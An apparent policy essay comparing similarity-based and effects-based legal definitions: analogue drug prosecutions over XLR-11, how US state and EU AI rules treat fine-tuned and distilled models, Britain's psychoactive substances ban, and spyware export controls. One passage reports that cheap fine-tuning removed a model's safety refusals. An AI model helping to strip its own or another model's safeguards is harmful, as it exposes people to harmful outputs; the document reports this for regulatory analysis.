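Zencense's spice contained XLR-11, a synthetic cannabinoid that featured in cases before at least four juries. Spice makers had used JWH-018 until the DEA put it in Schedule I in March 2011, then moved to AM-2201. In the spring of 2012, with Congress about to ban AM-2201, many moved to XLR-11, which the DEA listed in May 2013. A Zencense saleswoman testified that "we were just staying one step ahead of legality". By March 2019 the company's owners, Benjamin Galecki and Charles Burton Ritchie, had faced prosecutions in three states, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemist Who Clashed with DEA at Center of Drug Saga Appeal* (2019).

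The government's own chemists disagreed about the molecule. Judge Shedd (2018), in *US v. Charles Ritchie*, explains that one section of the DEA decides whether the agency regards a substance as an analogue. In the spring of 2012, that section consulted Arthur Berrier, a senior research chemist elsewhere in the agency, about UR-144. The experts in the case treated UR-144 as indistinguishable from XLR-11. Berrier concluded that it was not substantially similar in structure to JWH-018. According to Judge Agee, in *United States v. Benjamin Galecki*, the section eventually decided that it was, but only after the events in the Virginia indictment, during which Zencense was shipping the drug.

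The first Virginia jury deadlocked on every count. Before the second trial the defense asked for Berrier's testimony, and the judge refused, accepting the government's claim that his opinion was part of its private deliberations. Two chemistry professors gave the same opinion instead, and prosecutors questioned these "hired guns" about their fees. The jurors wrote to the judge that they were "basically hung" on similarity. After the judge urged them to keep trying, they convicted.

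The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia, vacated those convictions in 2018. The government had already given Berrier's opinion to defendants in other cases, and anyone could read it online. Shedd wrote that it was "accessible to everyone but the jurors in this case". The trial judge then ruled that Berrier's testimony would only have repeated what the professors said, but the Fourth Circuit vacated the convictions again in 2019 and ordered a new trial. Jurors might have reached a different verdict if they had heard the doubts of a DEA scientist who had no fee at stake.

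A jury in Nevada did hear from Berrier but still convicted both men over XLR-11, while acquitting them over AM-2201. Each received 20 years, the mandatory minimum for running a continuing criminal enterprise. Felman and colleagues report that the sentencing judge had "serious concerns", because a seller may not know whether a sale was illegal until a jury decides. In Texas, a jury acquitted a retailer and its owners of every analogue charge over Zencense products containing XLR-11. The acquittal does not prove that the jurors found the molecules different, since they may have doubted what the owners knew. Even so, wholesalers went to prison over a product that a shop had sold without being convicted.

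Galecki and Ritchie asked the Supreme Court to hear their Nevada case in August 2024. The Court's *Order List* (2024) for November 12 records that it refused without comment, which is not a ruling on the merits. Gorsuch noted that he would have taken up two other petitions that day but wrote nothing about Galecki and Ritchie's, although it quoted his words from *Makkar*. The government had argued, among other things, that the question hardly mattered any more because XLR-11 had been in Schedule I for 11 years. A challenge limited to one molecule can easily lose its practical importance in this way, since the DEA may list the drug by name long before the appeals are over.

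### Why vagueness challenges usually fail

Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano (2024), in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, told the Supreme Court that, by October 2024, every federal appeals court that had decided a vagueness challenge to the act had rejected it. They argued that similarity is a question of fact, that juries often have to choose between rival experts, on DNA for example, and that the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt protects defendants in close cases. They added that Congress uses the word "similar" in other laws, such as one covering any bomb, grenade "or similar device".

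*Johnson v. United States* (2015) does not rule out this view. The Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that made judges imagine the "ordinary case" of a crime, but it accepted that juries can apply a loose standard to real events. In *United States v. Larson* (2018), the Fourth Circuit reasoned that the Analogue Act sets this acceptable kind of standard, because jurors compare real molecules. Larson, who had received a life sentence for distributing an analogue that killed someone, had not raised vagueness at trial, which made his appeal much harder to win. The court left open whether the act is too vague on its face.

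Courts also rely on the knowledge requirement, because a person who knows that a drug is illegal already has the warning that the vagueness doctrine is meant to guarantee. Zencense kept secret storage units and imported XLR-11 from China under false labels, so the Ninth Circuit thought its owners "poorly positioned" to complain of inadequate notice.

This reasoning works for someone who knew the drug was illegal, but it is weaker when prosecutors rely on knowledge of the drug's features. One of those features is substantial similarity, and it is hard to see how a seller can know that two structures are substantially similar when qualified chemists disagree. The Supreme Court partly acknowledged this in *McFadden*, saying that a stricter knowledge requirement would not cure the problem if the similarity test is itself indeterminate.

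### No agreed measure

Defense lawyers reply that chemistry has no agreed measure of similarity for a jury to apply. They compare the task to asking a mathematician whether 3 is substantially similar to 4. The prosecution's first chemist in Nevada accepted that no scientific definition existed and said he used his "own criteria". According to Felman and colleagues, he also agreed that chemists who disagreed with him were reasonable, and he considered properties that the DEA's chemists leave out. A group of independent scientists once tried to write a method for identifying analogues but disbanded when they could not agree on one.

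Prelogar and colleagues answered by citing a 1985 letter in which the American Chemical Society told Congress that the phrase was "meaningful to scientists". The society wrote it before anyone had tried to apply the act, so chemists' later testimony under oath is better evidence.

The Ninth Circuit suggested that two structures are similar enough if they share a significant core and the remaining differences do not materially change the substance's "relevant characteristics". Felman and colleagues object that the core shared by XLR-11 and JWH-018 is very common in medicinal chemistry, so the structural test would add almost nothing to the comparison of effects. The government answers that the jury must still find a match in atoms and bonds, and that the court offered its test as only one way to prove similarity.

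The defense is right that there is no measure of similarity, but Galecki and Ritchie were poor examples of people trapped by that uncertainty, because they changed drugs whenever the law caught up. A more careful seller would face the same uncertainty, and private advice might not help. A lawyer and a chemist had both told the two men that XLR-11 was not an analogue. Neither adviser would testify, for fear of incriminating himself, and the government declined to give the advisers immunity.

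### What a similarity clause needs

A similarity clause should name the item for comparison. The Analogue Act allows comparison with any drug in Schedules I and II, and its text does not clearly require comparing structure and effect with the same drug. In a Nevada case, the jury had to compare both with JWH-018. The Ninth Circuit relied on this requirement when it upheld the convictions, because it meant that any change in structure that greatly weakened the drug's effect would take the new substance outside the definition.

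The clause should also state which property to measure and how similar a variant must be to be covered. The 1996 encryption rule came nearer to this than the Analogue Act does, because it named the 56-bit DES cipher "or anything of equivalent strength". Experts can argue about strength, but exporters knew that was the property to compare. A rule about AI models "similar" to a named one would also have to choose a property.

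Somebody must be able to decide for everyone whether a drug is substantially similar. A verdict settles this only for the people on trial, so Texas and Nevada juries could reach opposite results over the same product. The DEA forms its own view of each substance, but juries need not follow it, and Felman and colleagues say the government does not publish a list of those views. Publishing the list might not be enough. In *Roberts*, the Second Circuit raised the possibility that the agency's statements give no real notice, because the act leaves the decision to the courts.

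Finally, people need a way to get a ruling in advance. The day after the DEA raided Zencense's Nevada warehouse in July 2012, Ritchie showed an agent around the Florida factory, gave him samples, and offered to close that day if the agent said he was doing anything illegal. The Ninth Circuit thought a jury could dismiss the tour as a change of tactics after the raid. But the agent did not know whether the product contained an analogue and, according to Agee, gave no opinion either way. A binding answer within a fixed time would have protected an honest seller and stopped a dishonest one from using uncertainty about the law as an excuse.

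With advance rulings, a drug seller could submit one compound after another until the agency cleared one, then sell it until the DEA listed it by name. This risk is smaller where the regulator deals with a handful of known companies and can attach conditions to its ruling or withdraw it when the facts change.

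## Deciding which versions and copies of a model are covered

The juries in the XLR-11 cases had to decide whether two drugs were similar, but nobody doubted that one batch of XLR-11 was the same drug as the next. It is harder to decide whether two versions of an AI model count as the same model. A developer may release a dozen products from one training run, and if it publishes the weights, other companies can make thousands more and sell them under their own names. The California, New York and Illinois acts impose duties for each frontier model but do not specify when an altered copy becomes a separate model.

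### What comes out of one training run

A derived model is any model made from an earlier one. The most common kind is a fine-tuned model. A developer usually starts with a base model that only continues text, then fine-tunes it into versions that chat, write code or reason at length. Fine-tuning changes the original model's weights only slightly, so the new model keeps nearly all of the original's knowledge and skill.

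A fine-tuned copy of a model may not keep the original's safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi and colleagues, reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, made it comply with most harmful requests.

Compressing a model takes even less work. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, and the smaller copy often loses only a little ability. Pruning deletes the weights that matter least. Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights. None of these methods needs much training, so they add little or nothing to a compute count.

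A distilled model, or student, need not contain any weights from its teacher, the stronger model whose answers it is trained on. A company can collect those answers through an ordinary paid account, without the consent of the teacher's developer.

### How much distillation transfers

*DeepSeek-R1*, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, reports a direct test of training small models on a large model's output. DeepSeek used its 671-billion-parameter R1 model to produce most of about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned smaller open models on them. On a 2024 American mathematics contest, R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems, and one of the smaller models, about a twentieth of R1's size, solved 72.6 percent. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, the model solved only 47 percent.

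Fine-tuning can improve a model with very little computing. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's score on the same contest from 8 problems out of 30 to 15. In that time, the chips could have performed at most about 2.5×10^19 operations, one four-millionth of California's threshold.

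Both results make distillation look somewhat more effective than it is. Contest mathematics has answers that a program can check, and the students were already capable models whose original training had cost far more than the distillation. A student may match its teacher at algebra and still do much worse on questions about chemistry.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The alleged scale indicates how much the developers valued Claude's answers, but not how much their own models improved.

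### Updates by the original developer

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, as do New York and Illinois. None of the three defines that phrase.

The phrase improves on the Analogue Act in one way, by identifying the developer's existing model as the item for comparison, but it does not specify which property to compare. If an update makes a model much better at breaking into computers, the developer has to change only the release date among the seven items that every frontier developer must publish. If the update instead adds spoken output, the report must list a new type of output, although the danger may be the same.

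The criterion that large frontier developers must write for themselves can be precise. For example, Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy called for a full new assessment after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning or a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also accounts for better training methods. The criterion has legal force under the New York State Senate's amended text, because the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a criterion, and in Illinois large ones do not have to until 2028.

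The EU mostly avoids the problem of counting versions. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its large initial training run, and everything the same provider later develops from that run is still the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that this includes fine-tuning before or after release. A provider whose model counts as a systemic risk must keep assessing it throughout the model's life, so calling an update minor does not remove that duty.

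Continuous assessment could mean repeating expensive tests for every version unless the rules provide some relief. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, lets providers reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. It also eases duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

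The reference model must have come through a full assessment with acceptable results, or have been on the market before the code appeared, and the provider must know enough about its design and safeguards. The provider then compares the new model with it, one risk at a time, under three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- On short tests relevant to that risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin.
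- No known difference in design, abilities or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

A model that passes can skip evaluation by outside experts, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that such a model may also be exempt from the published summaries. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer training Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the developer shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little more to do for those two models.

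This is the best similarity test in current AI law. It specifies the reference model, the property to compare and the permitted difference, and similarity reduces a provider's duties instead of creating them. A provider that cannot show similarity does the full assessment, whereas the Analogue Act made defendants bear the risk of an unclear comparison. A separate bill, Illinois SB 3444, has a looser version that excuses a developer who "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" from a model it has already evaluated. That wording requires no test scores, so a developer could qualify without looking carefully for differences.

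### Changes by another company

When another company alters a model, the law must also decide who is responsible for the result. The European Commission treats the modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

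The threshold is relative because the same fine-tuning data requires more computation on a larger model. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed amount of fine-tuning compute instead. If a modifier does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

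The fallback has the odd effect that a modifier's duties can depend on whether another company keeps its training compute secret. If the original model was trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, a third of that is 10^26, but the fallback threshold is only about 3.3×10^24. A company that uses 5×10^24 FLOP for fine-tuning is therefore well below the threshold if the original developer publishes its compute, but above it if the figure is secret and impossible to estimate.

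The duties also rise sharply at the threshold. A modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model need only document its own changes and data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission, test the model and manage its risks.

The one-third test has the precision that the Analogue Act lacks. But it measures the amount of compute used in a modification, and Qi and colleagues showed that a few cents' worth can remove a model's safeguards. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that it should foresee those of smaller ones. That is fair for well-known modifications such as removing refusals, but a provider that has published its weights cannot recall them when somebody finds a new method. Because the threshold is only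 "indicative", the Commission can still act against a small but dangerous modification, though this leaves everyone below the threshold with somewhat less certainty.

The American states reach a similar result through their definition of a developer. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns that fine-tuning could push a model over the compute threshold, because it counts toward the model's total, and advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. But under the text of California's law on Counsel Stack, a "frontier developer" must itself have used enough compute to meet the threshold.

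Under California's definitions of model and developer, a frontier model can have no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and another trains it further with 2×10^25. The total is 1.1×10^26, but neither company used 10^26, so on the natural reading neither is a frontier developer. The bill that the Illinois Senate sent to the House, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, is less clear. It refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the computing power used in the original run. The second company could therefore be covered in Illinois but exempt in California.

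### New York's distillation clause

Of the three states, only New York included distillation in its definition. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original bill, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered a model produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the compute cost exceeded $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

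Each part of that definition left something out. In supervised learning, the student copies example answers. A company could instead have the teacher score answers the student wrote itself, which is reinforcement learning and arguably outside the clause. The clause also left out a student as large as its teacher. It didn't cover a model distilled from a student either, because it applied only to distillation from a model that met the compute test itself.

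The similarity requirement would have raised a familiar problem, because it specified that a model be compared with its teacher but not which capabilities to compare or how close they had to be. DeepSeek's small student model scored within about seven percentage points of its teacher, R1, in one mathematics contest. A court applying New York's wording would have had to decide whether that was close enough, and whether to compare performance in history and chemistry as well.

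The clause with the $5 million floor would mainly have reached small models made by large companies, because the bill's duties fell only on a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) objected that the floor would catch start-ups. Its example was a company with $30 million in capital that had spent $5 million on distillation and would have to write protocols for disasters killing or seriously injuring 100 people. That company's product could have been a frontier model, but the company would not have been a large developer. The March 2026 amendments deleted the clause.

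### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3×10^26 FLOP and publishes the figure. A second company fine-tunes the model with 10^24 FLOP. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the fine-tuning costs about $1.4 million.

A third company distills the original into a new model with 10 billion parameters, training it on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) generated by the original. The Commission's guidelines give the formula 6 × parameters × tokens for training compute. The result here is 1.2×10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $170,000 at the same prices.

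The EU does not count the compute used to train the teacher, but when it tests for systemic risk, it counts the compute used to generate private training data, including answers the company discards. Generating text takes roughly a third as much computation per parameter as training. If the teacher uses 200 billion parameters for each token, generating 2 trillion tokens takes 2 × 200 billion × 2 trillion, or 8×10^23 FLOP. The student's total is then 9.2×10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. If the company kept only one answer in 13, the total would exceed the threshold.

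| Rule | The company that fine-tunes | The company that distills |
|---|---|---|
| California; New York as amended | Nothing. The result is a frontier model, but the company did not itself use 10^26 FLOP | Nothing. The student is far below 10^26 FLOP |
| Illinois | Probably nothing, though the wording is less clear | Nothing |
| New York's original bill | Nothing. The company is not a large developer | Nothing. The training run cost less than $5 million |
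| EU guidelines | No provider duties. It used 1/300 of the original compute, and the line is 1/3 | Ordinary provider duties if it sells the student in the EU: documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| EU "similarly safe" test | Not needed, because it has no systemic-risk duties | Not needed, unless the Commission designates the student as a systemic risk |

The original developer still has duties for the original model under every regime in force by January 2027. If it also made the small student, the EU would probably treat the student as part of the same model, because the EU guidelines mention distillation among the ways a provider develops a model. In the American states, the student would probably need no transparency report, since its own training used fewer than 10^26 operations. A regulator could argue that distillation is a "material modification" of the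 original, which would add the original's compute to the student's total. That argument is harder to make in New York, because the state deleted its distillation clause.

### The accusation against Chinese developers

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

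Chinese officials defended training on another model's output as a standard technique in July talks, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). A US official told Reuters that the US government considers the practice the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper. It said it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's output, but that web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

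That defense would be a serious problem for a clause like New York's. The clause covered any use of a larger model's output, with no minimum share and no requirement of intent. AI-written text is now so common on the web that almost any new model has been trained on some of a larger model's output. The EU excludes publicly accessible synthetic data from its compute count because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text.

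Proof would be difficult even where the copying was deliberate, because a regulator would need facts from both companies. The American company has the records of the questions and knows the size of the teacher model, while the Chinese company knows what it trained on. An honest distiller might not know whether it was covered, because developers often keep the size and training compute of closed models secret.

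The $100 million test would also have exempted many distillers. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. At that price, a company could distill 17 models before its spending passed $100 million. Even if New York had proved its case, the bill did not prohibit distillation. It would have required the company to publish a safety protocol, report incidents and keep unreasonably dangerous models off the market. A government that wants to stop the copying needs contract law, export controls or better account checks.

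### What small firms would pay

The burden on companies that adapt open models depends mostly on where the threshold falls. On the price assumptions above, a company would have to spend about $139 million modifying the 3×10^26 model before the EU treated the company as a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will stay below the one-third threshold.

For a small original model, trained with 10^23 FLOP, a third of that compute costs only about $46,000, which a small business could spend on a specialized product. The business would then have to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarize its new training data. These duties are modest for a company that knows what data it used, and the guidelines limit them to the modification. Requiring every fine-tuner to repeat the original developer's safety tests would be much worse, because the tests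 could cost more than the product.

A better rule for developers who modify a model would keep a compute threshold and cover changes below it only if they deliberately remove safeguards or add a listed dangerous ability. Most small firms could then ignore the law, and those unsure whether their changes are covered could ask the regulator for a binding answer before release.

The law should instead judge distilled models by their own abilities, because their ancestry is hard to prove and is a poor guide to their danger. A model that can help build a weapon is no safer if its developer trained it from scratch. Ancestry could still decide who has to run the tests, because a developer that knowingly trains a model mainly on a frontier model's private answers has good reason to check what the new model learned.

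## Defining by effect: psychoactive substances and intrusion software

A rule that covers a model because of its abilities, regardless of which models it was derived from, is an effects-based definition. Britain wrote such a definition into its criminal law with the *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, after years of banning designer drugs by name and by chemical structure. The Act defines a psychoactive substance as anything "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it", unless it is exempt. Consuming includes breathing in fumes. A substance has a psychoactive effect if it changes a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system.

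A chemist cannot escape a definition based on psychoactive effect by altering a molecule, because customers pay for that effect. A new compound that gives a high is covered from the day somebody makes it.

The definition also describes beer and coffee, so the act needs exemptions. ACMD's *Alkyl nitrites* (2024), a report by the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, lists six exempt groups:

- drugs already controlled under the Misuse of Drugs Act
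- medicinal products
- alcohol
- nicotine and tobacco
- caffeine
- food without a prohibited ingredient

The Act exempts health care and approved research activities. Barrister Blogger's *The Psychoactive Substances Act is a bad law* (2016) complained that the definition probably still covered flowers, incense and air freshener, but accepted that nobody would be prosecuted for selling flowers. The wording of the offenses protects florists. To convict someone of possessing a substance with intent to supply it, for example, prosecutors must prove that the person knew or suspected it was psychoactive and meant somebody to consume it for that effect. That offense carries a maximum sentence of seven years. Possession for personal use is a crime only in prisons and other custodial institutions.

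### Poppers

The first serious dispute, over alkyl nitrites, or "poppers", began before the act was in force. Poppers are liquids whose vapor gives a rush lasting a few minutes and relaxes certain muscles. Many gay men use them to make sex less painful. While the bill was in Parliament, ministers assumed that poppers were psychoactive and began considering an exemption for them.

In February 2016 the government asked the council for advice. ACMD (2016) replied about three weeks later that poppers needed no exemption because the act did not cover them. The council's consensus was that a psychoactive substance acts on the brain directly. Poppers widen blood vessels, and the user feels a rush as blood flow increases. The council considered this an indirect effect because the vessels lie outside the blood-brain barrier. It acknowledged that the act did not mention direct or indirect effects.

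The responsible minister accepted the council's reading six days later. In *Psychoactive Substances Act and the alkyl nitrites (“poppers”)*, Bradley (2016) ended the exemption review, since only a substance that meets the definition can be exempted. She understood that poppers were unique in acting indirectly and that the council's reading had no further implications for the act.

Defendants soon disputed what the definition covered. In 2017, David Nutt, a neuroscientist and former chair of the council, wrote a report for men convicted of possessing nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, with intent to supply it. According to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2017), Nutt argued that the gas fell outside the definition largely because its effect on the nervous system was indirect. The Court of Appeal refused to admit the report in that case. In *R v Rochester* in August 2018, it held that nitrous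 oxide was psychoactive and that indirect effects counted.

That ruling brought poppers back within the definition, and they had no exemption. The Home Secretary asked ACMD for new advice in August 2020. In the May 2024 letter accompanying its report, ACMD recommended exempting any product that contains an alkyl nitrite, contains no other psychoactive substance and is not banned by other laws. It knew of no prosecution over poppers under the act, but sellers had spent almost six years unsure whether they were breaking the law.

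Sellers often label the bottles as room deodorizer or nail polish remover and mark them "not for inhalation". According to the ACMD, the label may lead some buyers to drink the liquid, which is far more dangerous than inhaling it.

### Laughing gas and the medicines exemption

Nitrous oxide is also an anesthetic, and caterers use it to whip cream. Chemistry World's *Nitrous oxide causes UK drug law confusion* reports that judges in Southwark and Taunton ruled in August 2017 that the gas was a medicinal product and therefore exempt. The Taunton judge dismissed the case before him. According to The Independent, the act did not make clear that the gas was exempt only when used as a medicine.

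These rulings did not bind other courts, but they prompted four men to seek appeals against their convictions for possessing the gas with intent to supply it. Police had seized 13,800 canisters from a storage unit that one of them rented, and he said he whipped cream for a small catering business. In *Chapman & Ors, R v* (2017), the Court of Appeal rejected all four applications. The act takes its definition of a medicinal product from medicines regulations that implement a European directive. The European Court of Justice had already interpreted that directive in a case where German prosecutors charged sellers of synthetic cannabinoids under medicines law because drug law did not cover the products. The European court decided that a substance that alters the body without benefiting health is not a medicine.

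The Court of Appeal therefore looked at how the canisters were made, sold and used. They were manufactured for catering and intended for parties, so they were not medicines. The court accepted that one product could be a medicine while another with an identical chemical composition was not. Under the contrary argument, caterers would also have had to follow the rules for medicines.

The court's answer was sensible, but it meant a chemical test alone could not show whether a canister was exempt. In November 2023 the government listed nitrous oxide by name in Class C of the ordinary drug law. This made it a crime to possess the gas with intent to inhale it for its effects, and exempted legitimate uses.

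### Proving an effect without testing on people

Prosecutors rely on laboratory tests and expert opinion to show that a substance is psychoactive, because it would be unethical to give an unknown drug to volunteers just to convict its seller. A forensic laboratory first identifies the substance by matching it to a reference sample. For many compounds, scientists then carry out in-vitro tests, outside a living body. They expose cells, or material taken from cells, to the compound and measure whether it attaches to a receptor as known drugs do, and whether it switches the receptor on or blocks it. An expert explains to the court why a substance that does this would affect a person's mind.

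The last step is weak because a compound can activate a receptor in a dish but never reach the brain in a living person. Defendants in several synthetic cannabinoid cases argued that such tests were not enough, but Crown Court judges ruled against them, according to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018). *A Highlight of Recent Drugs Case Law* (2018), a summary by the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row, reports that, according to *Chapman*, the law does not require a human study.

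Once scientists have tested a compound, the government can supply the same statements to every police force. If the compound is new, the police must commission the tests and decide whether the case is worth the wait. This process is faster than the American listing process. It is also much less open to argument than asking each jury whether two molecules are alike, because receptor tests produce measurements. But a seller of a new compound still gains some time.

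### What happened after the British ban

The act required a review after 30 months. Home Office researchers compared police records, surveys, hospital data and deaths from before and after May 2016. Because the ban covered the whole country at once, they had no comparison group, and they warned that they could not conclusively attribute any change to the act.

The ban had a clear effect on shops. Within six months, police had identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling the drugs and 31 that had closed. Of 104 British websites that investigators believed were selling them, 68 closed or dropped the products when the ban began, 17 said they were moving to the EU, and 19 carried on. Only three of those 19 were still active by August 2017.

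Much of this happened before officers could use the new powers. Police and trading standards officials in Scotland had almost ended retail sales by October 2015, and officials in Northern Ireland had done the same under consumer protection rules, so closing shops evidently did not require an effects-based definition.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 16 to 59 who used the drugs in the past year, England and Wales | 244,000 (2015/16) | 143,000 (2016/17); 121,000 (2017/18) |
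| Share of users who got their last supply from a shop | 25% | 13% |
| Share who got it from a stranger | 2% | 8% |
| Calls from health workers to the poisons service, year to May | 669 (2015); 464 (2016) | 143 (2017) |
| Related deaths, England and Wales, year to April | 42 | 30 |
| Related deaths, Scotland, year to April | 125 | 304 |
| Adults in treatment for these drugs in prisons and other secure settings, England | 3,609 | 4,816 |

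The fall in use is the best evidence that the act worked. It was statistically significant, and use of other illegal drugs did not fall in the same year. People who used other illegal drugs accounted for the drop, so the likely cause was higher prices and less convenient supply rather than respect for the law. The exception was nitrous oxide, which about 2.3 percent of adults used in both 2013/14 and 2017/18, even though selling it for that use had become illegal by then.

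However, the survey covers only households, so it misses most homeless people and all prisoners. Drug workers in Manchester reported that dealers appeared near the old shops almost immediately. Synthetic cannabinoids from test purchases there were up to 700 times stronger than those the shops had sold, though strength was rising in other countries too.

Deaths are harder to interpret. A fall from 42 to 30 deaths is too small to mean much. Most of Scotland's increase involved etizolam, a sedative that people usually took with heroin or methadone. The Home Office cited reports that some vulnerable users had switched from the newly banned products to older drugs such as heroin, but had no figures on how many. The government also banned a large group of synthetic cannabinoids under the older drug law in December 2016, and that ban may explain later changes.

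New drugs kept appearing, with British laboratories identifying eight in 2015/16 and eight in 2016/17. The Home Office suggested that sellers still had a reason to avoid the older law because its penalties were heavier. In 2017 the average prison term for possession with intent to supply was 10 months under the new act, compared with 15 to 45 months for comparable offenses under the old one. Chemists abroad were also trying to avoid other countries' lists, which a British definition could not affect.

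In *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), Transform, which campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, called the review an admission of extensive failure, while the Home Office concluded that the act had achieved most of its main aims. The figures indicate that the ban ended open sale and probably reduced casual use, but did little for the heaviest users. Courts upheld the definition, and nobody found a chemical way around it.

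### Ireland and New Zealand

Ireland had passed a similar law in 2010. Its Criminal Justice (Psychoactive Substances) Act covers substances that stimulate or depress the central nervous system and cause hallucinations or a "significant" change in thinking, mood, behavior or movement. It also covers substances that cause dependence. The word "significant" keeps the law from covering florists, but it also gives prosecutors more to prove. By 2015 they had won only a handful of cases, and an Irish detective told the BBC that scientists had been unable to supply the evidence.

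Most of the shops closed anyway. Ireland had about 100 in early 2010 and roughly ten by the end of the year. In the national drug survey, past-year use fell from 3.5 percent of adults in 2010/11 to 0.8 percent in 2014/15. This was partly due to an older method, since in May 2010, three months before the new act, the government had banned some 200 substances under its ordinary drug law. Shopkeepers with leases and bank accounts were also easy to deter, whereas a street dealer who already sells heroin has less to fear from one more offense.

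New Zealand's parliament passed the Psychoactive Substances Act in July 2013 by 119 votes to 1. The Act covered anything capable of affecting the user's mind, but a company could sell a product if it persuaded a regulator that the product posed no more than a low risk of harm. This put the burden of proof on the seller rather than on prosecutors, who in Britain have to prove that a substance has a psychoactive effect.

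While the government wrote the testing rules, it let fewer than 50 existing products stay on sale under interim approvals. About 150 licensed shops sold them, down from thousands of corner stores before. The remaining shops drew crowds, and residents and local councils complained. News reports of addiction followed, and an election was due. In May 2014 Parliament canceled every interim approval.

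The same amendment stopped the regulator from using animal tests as evidence that a product was safe, though it could still use them as evidence of harm. Protesters had objected to animals suffering for the sake of recreational drugs. But ethics committees normally require animal results before they let researchers give a new drug to people, and no accepted set of laboratory tests could replace animal tests for detecting long-term harms. Applicants therefore had no practical way to produce the required evidence. They also faced an application fee of about NZ$175,000 and testing that officials expected to cost NZ$1 million to NZ$2 million per product.

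When the health ministry reviewed the law in 2018, no product had been approved. The scheme had become a complete ban, though Parliament had never explicitly voted for one. Illegal sales continued, and the chief coroner provisionally linked 40 to 45 deaths in about a year from mid-2017 to synthetic cannabinoids. In 2019 Parliament moved two of the most dangerous of these drugs into Class A by name.

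New Zealand's experience shows that the list of acceptable evidence can matter more than the definition. It does not show that approving low-risk drugs is impossible, because nobody got to try it under workable rules. An AI law that allowed release only after a developer proved a model safe could be similarly unworkable if no accepted test could prove it.

### Intrusion software

Export officials defined spyware by its effects. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and on civilian technology with military uses. The controls cover encryption, defined partly by key length. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, the members added controls related to "intrusion software".

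To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or alter data, or change a program's "standard execution path" so that the program runs instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, copy protection and tools for tracking lost devices.

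The members controlled the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology, meaning technical knowledge, for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because a traveler with an infected laptop would then have been an exporter. As with the British drug definition, a seller cannot escape the control by rewriting the code if the product still breaks into phones.

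But defenders do the same things. Sergey Bratus and three other computer security researchers pointed out in 2014 that changing a program's execution path is an ordinary technique that security products use to block attacks and engineers use to repair software while it runs. Companies also hire testers to break into their networks, and the testers' tools must get past the same protections as a criminal's.

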